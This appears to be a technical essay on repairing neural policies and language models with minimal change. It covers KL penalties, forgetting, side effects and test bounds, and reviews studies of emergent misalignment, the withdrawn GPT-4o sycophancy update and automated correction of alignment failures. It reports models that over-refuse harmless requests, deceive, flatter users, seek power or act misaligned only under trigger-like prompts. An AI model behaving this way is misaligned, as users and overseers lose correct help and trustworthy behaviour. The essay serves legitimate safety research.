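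No amount of training can produce the smallest repair for the junction vehicle, because chance in the environment partly determines whether it crashes. If each complete run is treated as one output, that repair multiplies the probability of every crashing run by 0.25 and that of every other run by 1.031. The vehicle would still never brake at B1, yet it would crash there about 20% of the time instead of 50%. Training can change whether the vehicle brakes, but not how likely it is to crash if it carries on.

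The owner also cannot use $\text{KL}(\pi' \| \pi)$ to find the best policy the vehicle can carry out, because it is infinite for any policy that brakes or takes the detour, and the old policy never does either. The reverse divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi \| \pi')$, is finite as long as the new policy keeps some probability of each old action. The smallest repair then brakes with probability 0.75 at both B junctions and never takes the detour, with a divergence of 0.111 nats. Without the restriction to actions the vehicle can carry out, the minimum would be 0.026 nats.

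### Penalties and multipliers

The commonest practical method is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Training maximises the average reward minus $\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi' \| \pi)$, and *Retaining by Doing* gives the policy that achieves the maximum:

$$\pi'(y) \propto \pi(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If the reward is −1 for an unsafe output and 0 for any other, this has the same form as the smallest repair, except that the owner chooses $\beta$ instead of the limit. In the example, $\beta = 1$ leaves 1.5% of outputs unsafe, $\beta = 0.5$ leaves 0.56%, and meeting the 1% limit exactly takes $\beta \approx 0.71$. On a prompt where the old policy failed half the time, that value would still leave 20% of outputs unsafe, which violates the limit if it applies to each prompt. This is acceptable if the specification limits only the average over all prompts, and in that case using the same $\beta$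 for every prompt gives the smallest average divergence.

A multiplier removes the need to guess $\beta$. The owner states the limit, and training minimises the KL divergence plus $\lambda$ times the amount by which the unsafe rate exceeds $\varepsilon$. After each batch of outputs, the program updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat u - \varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\hat u$ is the measured unsafe rate and $\eta$ is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls once it has room to spare. Ideally it settles at 1.42 in the example. In practice, 1,000 outputs from a policy exactly at the limit contain about 10 unsafe ones, give or take 3, so $\lambda$ keeps fluctuating unless the batches are large.

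The penalty limits the average divergence on the training prompts, and the multiplier also controls the average unsafe rate there. Neither method proves anything about inputs outside that sample, so the divergence and the unsafe rate could be higher on other prompts. For example, STLGym's fine-tuned cruise controllers still crashed in some tests.

### Replay, selected layers and low-rank changes

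Replay mixes ordinary examples into the repair data, which keeps the error low on those examples. The owner hopes they represent everything else the policy does. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests replay with substitute data, for owners who don't have the original training set. Combining replay with a light KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$) reduced forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the models learned the new task as well as with standard fine-tuning. A penalty ten times as strong almost eliminated forgetting but slightly slowed learning.

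Another option is to train only some layers. The other layers' weights stay the same, but their outputs can still change because the trained layers may pass them different inputs.

Low-rank training, or LoRA, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $A has only a few rows and $B$ has the same small number of columns. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The low rank limits how many independent directions the change can have but not its size, so even a rank-1 change can be large.

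The evidence on whether LoRA limits forgetting is mixed. In the replay experiments, standard LoRA fine-tuning caused severe forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot policies on a series of tasks and found little forgetting when it combined a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning and LoRA. Removing any of the three brought the forgetting back. LoRA therefore seems to help in some combinations, but it does not reliably prevent forgetting on its own.

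### Does staying close preserve other abilities?

Shenfeld and colleagues provide the best-known evidence in *RL's Razor*, which compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (training a model to reproduce answers supplied from outside). They trained a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. To measure forgetting, they tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Training settings affect both learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

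The models improved on the new task with reinforcement learning and kept their old abilities almost unchanged. They also improved with supervised fine-tuning, but forgot substantially, most of all in mathematics. The reinforcement learning used a binary reward for correctness and no KL penalty.

KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image network. Another experiment tested whether the divergence mattered more than the training method. It used the image-task labels that were closest to the old network's outputs while still being entirely correct. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

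They attribute this to reinforcement learning being on-policy, meaning that the model trains on outputs it has just generated. They prove that sampling from a policy and discarding the failures gives the closest distribution to that policy, in KL divergence, that never fails. This is the smallest repair when no failures are allowed. They also prove that on-policy training converges to the closest successful policy, under conditions that include a convex set of possible policies. The policies a neural network can represent generally don't form a convex set, so the theorem makes the tendency plausible for real models but doesn't guarantee it.

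*Retaining by Doing* also finds that on-policy data reduce forgetting. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on an arithmetic game, supervised fine-tuning raised its score by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks, including two safety tests, by 36.4. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, raised the score by 60.4 points without lowering the average. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports only a modest benefit from the standard KL penalty.

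*Retaining by Doing* tests a supervised method that samples answers from the original model and keeps only the correct ones. By the proof in *RL's Razor*, these answers come from the always-correct distribution closest to the original model's, yet training on them caused severe forgetting. This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the KL explanation. The forgetting likely occurred because the network fitted the particular samples too closely and overshot the distribution they came from. Generating new samples at the start of each pass through the data largely solved the problem. Anyone repairing a policy with its own filtered outputs should therefore regenerate them during training.

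### Which prompts to measure

A more serious challenge concerns where to measure the divergence. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that the models were unlikely to have seen. The table gives average accuracy for a 4-billion-weight model. GSPO is another form of reinforcement learning, and CPO is their method.

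| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO, KL penalty on current task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning still forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, but it forgot a lot. The KL penalty helped at this size, though the gain was not consistent across the three model sizes they tested. They argue that the penalty acts on the wrong prompts. An old ability depends on what the model does on old prompts, and the divergence there limits the loss:

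$$|\text{old score} - \text{new score}| \;\le\; B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\text{KL}}},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible scores, $H$ is the maximum reply length in tokens, and $\overline{\text{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token on old prompts. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a similar bound for small updates. Divergence on the new task is a good substitute only when the new prompts resemble the old ones.

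The formula uses the right quantity, but its bound is too loose to give much practical assurance. If replies have up to 1,000 tokens and scores run from 0 to 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 requires a divergence of no more than 0.000005 nats per token. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that most fine-tuning runs stayed within about 0.3 nats per token, the level around which helpfulness began to drop consistently. At 0.3, the bound allows even the maximum loss of 1. In the paper's experiments, safety and helpfulness fell as the divergence grew, but larger models lost less.

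CPO is meant to limit divergence on old prompts without using those prompts. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most, on the assumption that they matter most for that task, and penalises later changes to them. Protecting randomly chosen weights instead gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, almost the same as GSPO's. Using an L2 penalty on the weights that moved most gave only 57.4%, which Luo and colleagues attribute to many small changes adding up.

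CPO protects nothing during the first task because it has not yet recorded any movement. An owner making a single correction would therefore need an earlier checkpoint to identify which weights to protect. It is often easier for this owner to measure divergence from the old policy on ordinary prompts, which requires only the prompts and a copy of that policy, with no correct answers or original training data.

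*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that output divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting either. In a language model trained on science questions, supervised fine-tuning disrupted more of the internal circuits behind earlier abilities than reinforcement learning did, but it also taught the new task faster.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether fine-tuning can correct specific faults in language models. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes on one processor and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The agents worked on one fault at a time and tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks together. A method's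 score is the share of the gap between the model's old result and a perfect result that the method closed, averaged over the benchmarks. The table gives the best method's score.

| Failure | Behaviour to correct | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploiting a proxy for the real goal | 96% |
| Deception | stating known falsehoods under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
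| Jailbreaks | complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | letting a person's group shape the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | misusing personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | taking harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | making claims a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
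| Sycophancy | giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the best of many noisy scores, typically 150 or more. The agents mostly used supervised fine-tuning, but 74% of their 1,601 methods trained the model partly on its own outputs. To preserve other abilities, 63% added a KL penalty or replayed ordinary instructions. The best method for deception trained only a rank-8 change to the attention layers. It used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, to teach the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

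The limit on lost capability was loose. The evaluator tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, and rejected a method only if the new model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the old model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could lower a score by 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. Instruction following fell for all ten of the best methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Noise could explain any one of these falls but is unlikely to explain all ten. Anthropic, which took part in the research, wrote in its summary that the fixes did not degrade capabilities, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The three tests also can't show whether narrow training has changed unrelated behaviour.

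The corrections transferred well to other tests of the same failure. All ten leading methods beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In simulated conversations of up to five turns, the selected methods reduced the target behaviour in almost every case. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though this meant training each larger model again.

Transfer to unseen benchmarks depended on optimising for several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues had separate teams of agents optimise for a single jailbreak benchmark, each team improved its own score, but the average change on unseen benchmarks was close to zero. Some methods scored well by refusing almost every request.

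Excessive refusal also limited the repair of larger models. In a 32-billion-weight model, the agents worked on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Chen and colleagues rejected any version that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the original did. The best version that passed scored 21.6 out of 100 on their combined safety measure. Another scored 48.0 but failed the refusal check, as did 69 of the 73 rejected versions.

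An experiment on sycophancy directly tested the value of a KL term. Supervised fine-tuning alone closed at most 6.0% of the gap when the agents could use only unmodified public data, and 4.5% when they could also create their own. When the agents could choose their data freely and add a KL term, the figure rose to 18.7%. The whole gain can't be credited to staying close to the old model, because the agents could also use the KL term to teach the correction, by matching the model's answers under pressure to its answers without pressure. Each condition was run only once.

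Chen and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap across ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The result shows that a small dataset can correct particular behaviours in a model that has already received some alignment training, but it doesn't show that the dataset can replace the rest of the training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the corrections survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

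## Side effects on unrelated behaviour

A side effect is a change in behaviour on inputs where the specification did not require one. Owners welcome some side effects and don't mind others, so counting changed outputs is a poor way to judge whether a repair did harm.

### Four kinds of change

Sotoudeh and Thakur measure two kinds of side effect separately. Generalisation is the share of similar faults outside the repair list that the repair also corrects, and drawdown is the accuracy the network loses on dissimilar inputs. Their repair of the aircraft network generalised well with no measured drawdown. Fine-tuning corrected slightly more of the similar faults but had substantial drawdown.

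Low drawdown, meaning little loss of accuracy on unrelated inputs, is of little value unless the repair also worked. In the experiment on misclassified photographs, a cautious form of fine-tuning changed one layer and stopped when accuracy on held-out examples began to drop. Ordinary accuracy did not fall, but the network still misclassified at least 72% of the photographs it was meant to correct. Generalisation could not be measured on this task because the photographs had no common feature to show which others a good repair should correct.

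Evaluations should count new violations of other safety properties separately, because an accuracy score weights them the same as any other error. For example, decoupled repairs broke the HCAS network's mirror-image rule.

Other changes make behaviour neither better nor worse. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The reward applied only to answers given with the personality's prompt, but during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. The habit was mostly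 harmless, but a harmful one could spread from one setting to another in the same way.

### Which neighbouring requests should change?

Suppose a language model answers a prompt asking how to poison a neighbour's dog, and its owners repair it to refuse. Their specification lists only that prompt.

| Another request | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|
| The same question in French, or inside a story | Yes, to a refusal |
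| How to poison a neighbour's cat | Yes, to a refusal |
| Which foods are dangerous for dogs | No |
| What to do if a dog has eaten rat poison | No, and a refusal could cost the dog its life |
| How much chocolate would kill a 10-kilogram dog | Unclear |
| How to forge a signature | Not as part of this repair |

A worried dog owner and a malicious neighbour could ask the chocolate question in the same words, so the model's owners have to decide how the model should treat both. If the model used to answer the forgery question and now refuses, that is an improvement, but it also suggests that the repair changed behaviour far beyond poison and dogs. The owners should check whether the model has started refusing harmless requests too.

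The repair template doesn't specify whether answers to similar prompts should change, and the smallest change would make the model refuse only the listed prompt. The model's owners therefore need to write down which of those answers should change and which should stay the same, and keep some examples of each for testing.

Changes to a model's refusals are hard to confine to one subject. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-weight models to stop refusing requests in a single domain, either cybersecurity or safety. When they measured refusals across seven domains, they found that refusals had also fallen in unrelated ones such as bias, and that the effects of the safety training spread further than those of the cybersecurity training. The effect was greater between domains that the models represented similarly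 in their earlier layers. Including a small set of examples from the affected domains in the training largely restored the refusals there. The effects of training a model to refuse more can also spread, as the automated researchers' over-refusing models showed.

### What each measurement can show

A proof that the repair leaves outputs unchanged outside a region gives the strongest assurance, because it covers every input there. REASSURE offers such a proof for linear regions that don't touch a patch. But the proof covers only single decisions, and in the closed loop a different action inside the patch can send the system to states it would never have visited, where the unchanged policy may do badly. Keeping outputs the same outside the region also leaves any similar faults there unrepaired.

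Owners can also rerun the verifier on every property the old policy satisfied. If the proofs succeed, the repair has not broken any of those properties, though it may still have changed the policy's behaviour in ways they allow. The proofs do not cover requirements that nobody has written down.

Measuring held-out accuracy requires correct answers for examples that the repair did not use. Without correct answers, owners can still compare the old and new policies on sampled inputs, such as unlabelled records of ordinary use. The share of states that ReachECO changed is a measure of this kind. Such comparisons detect neutral changes as well as harmful ones, so someone has to judge which are harmful. If a language model chooses its words at random, two runs of the old model will also differ, and owners need to subtract that background difference before attributing the rest to the repair.

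Broad capability tests detect general damage. They also help to interpret other results, because a model that has become less able may give false answers that look like dishonesty. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) test science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following for this reason. They flag any model that loses more than 5 percentage points while its behaviour gets worse. A good score on such tests is weak evidence of safety, because a model can keep all its abilities and use them differently.

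### How much a clean test shows

Suppose a repair has made the policy worse on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and the owners test $n$ inputs drawn independently from ordinary use. The chance that they see no regression is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a repaired policy shows no regressions in 300 tests, we can be 95% confident that its regression rate is below about 1%. With 3,000 tests, the bound falls to about 0.1%. That may not be enough for a widely used system. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. If each asked one question a week, a regression on one question in 100,000 would affect 5,000 people a week. Ruling out a regression rate that high with the same confidence would take about 300,000 tests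 with no regressions.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. By the formula, the aircraft network's clean result on 5,466 inputs would limit the regression rate to 0.055%. But Sotoudeh and Thakur took their similar faults from 12 flat slices of the input space and sampled the correct inputs in a similar way. If all the points in a slice passed or failed together, the test would amount to only 12 independent trials, and the bound would be 22%. The right bound is probably between these figures. Likewise, asking a language model eight questions 100 times each gives 800 answers but very little evidence about a ninth question.

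Choosing a repair by its test results weakens the bound further. Suppose owners try 50 repairs, each of which causes regressions on 1% of inputs, and run 300 tests on each. Two or three repairs would probably pass all 300 tests by luck. The owners therefore need to run new tests on whichever repair they choose.

Even a perfect sample supports conclusions only about the distribution it came from. If owners sample only daytime driving, the tests can't bound the regression rate at night, no matter how many the policy passes.

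### Gains and losses that cancel

A repair can change many individual answers without changing the average. For example, a classifier could get 900 of 1,000 test images right both before and after a repair, even if the repair changes which images it gets right.

| | Right after repair | Wrong after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Right before repair | 840 | 60 |
| Wrong before repair | 60 | 40 |

Accuracy is 90% both before and after the repair, so average accuracy alone would show no side effects. But the repaired classifier gets 60 images wrong that it used to get right. If the test set contains 100 night-time images and all 60 are among them, the classifier now misclassifies at least 60% of the night-time images. Owners can find such losses by comparing the results before and after the repair on each input and looking for what the newly misclassified inputs have in common.

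### Narrow training that spread

The best-known evidence that narrow training can have broad effects is in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025), which reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code changed its answers on unrelated subjects. The 6,000 training examples paired requests for Python code with answers containing security flaws that the users hadn't asked for and the answers didn't mention.

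*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) puts the original rate of misaligned answers at 20% on eight questions selected for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate of how far the behaviour spread.

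Models in two control experiments did not become broadly misaligned. One group was trained on secure answers to the same requests, and the other on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, which seems to depend on what the answers imply about the assistant.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions per field. Every set of wrong advice caused more misalignment than the insecure code, while correct answers to the same questions caused none. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Reinforcement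 learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

To look for a mechanism, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that became more active after the harmful training and strengthened each one. The feature with the greatest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", is normally active during the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

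Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, so fine-tuning strengthens that character, including its other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering misaligned models by single features returned them almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

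### Replications in 2026

Later experiments confirm the effect but show that it depends heavily on the model and the data. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were among the largest, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code with both seeds. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12 models, but this is less surprising because the test included questions about harm and safety.

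Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They excluded test questions from the same field as the training data. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before training and $r'$ the rate afterwards, their score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, scores 0.5 because it is half the largest possible increase. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of capability, which may explain part of its score. Qwen's result may be due to the fine-tuning method, which left an important part of 48 of the model's 64 layers unchanged.

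Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, while Schreiber and Goldstein found a strong one. The choice of data probably explains much of the difference. On the eight original questions, the insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero in Domingues and colleagues' models too, but most of their other datasets had stronger effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, another 2026 paper, also used advice instead of code. Training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

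Models with the same overall rate also differed in specific kinds of behaviour. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight original questions. In 68% of the pairs, the scores for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, most often for deception. Fine-tuning on the insecure code raised the discrimination score by 0.18, even though the overall rate was zero.

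### How completely corrective training reverses it

A little corrective training seems to undo the damage. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps, so the repair generalised far beyond its training data. But on a wider set of tests, some behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the health advice was better at reducing the wider misalignment than at removing the original fault.

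Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can remain in settings that resemble the harmful training. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

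Mixing faulty and ordinary data from the start of training hid much more of the misalignment. With 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% with the Python prompt. In another test, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. After removing a fault, owners should therefore also test the model with prompts that resemble the faulty data.

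Some of the apparent speed of reversal may come from irrelevant features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model and protect it from a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. This is a good reason to match the length and style of corrective examples to the original data, though it doesn't refute the OpenAI result, since they tested only one model.

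### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

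Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead based on the user trial. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

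More tests of the same kind would not have helped. The 3/n bound covers only regressions that a test can detect, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the trial may have counted some of the sycophancy as an improvement. Testing each change separately could not have revealed a fault that appeared only when OpenAI combined them. Only the expert testers' impressions, though vague, revealed the problem. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measured results look good.

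### Whether these cases apply to minimal repair

None of these cases was a minimal repair. The experiments on insecure code and bad advice trained a fault into a model rather than removing one, and the GPT-4o update combined several changes meant to improve the model generally. A defender of minimal repair could reasonably argue that a small, targeted correction would not have affected unrelated behaviour in this way.

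Some of the evidence supports that defence. Training on secure code or correct advice, which is closer to what a repair does, did not cause broad misalignment. Less training also reduced the spread. In the seven training runs where insecure code had caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found earlier versions that had learned 93% of the task on average with no significant misalignment, though a test of 720 completions could miss a small effect. Training GPT-4o at 3% of the usual learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. But with the medical advice, no version learned at least 90% of the task without becoming misaligned.

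Rao and colleagues produced broad misalignment with a rank-1 change to the weights, so limiting the rank of an edit doesn't confine its effects to the targeted behaviour. Domingues and colleagues note that existing countermeasures, including penalties during training, reduce emergent misalignment without eliminating it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which a prompting method made two of six models more willing to carry out explicit requests for the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

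The experiment by Mushtaq and colleagues comes closest to an ordinary repair. Their training was similar to what an owner might use to make a model answer legitimate cybersecurity questions it had been refusing, and refusals fell in other domains as well. A specification that covers one subject therefore doesn't ensure that fine-tuning will affect only that subject. These results don't show how often a repair with a strict limit on drift would affect other subjects. They also don't cast doubt on a local patch whose owner has proved that outputs elsewhere stay the same.
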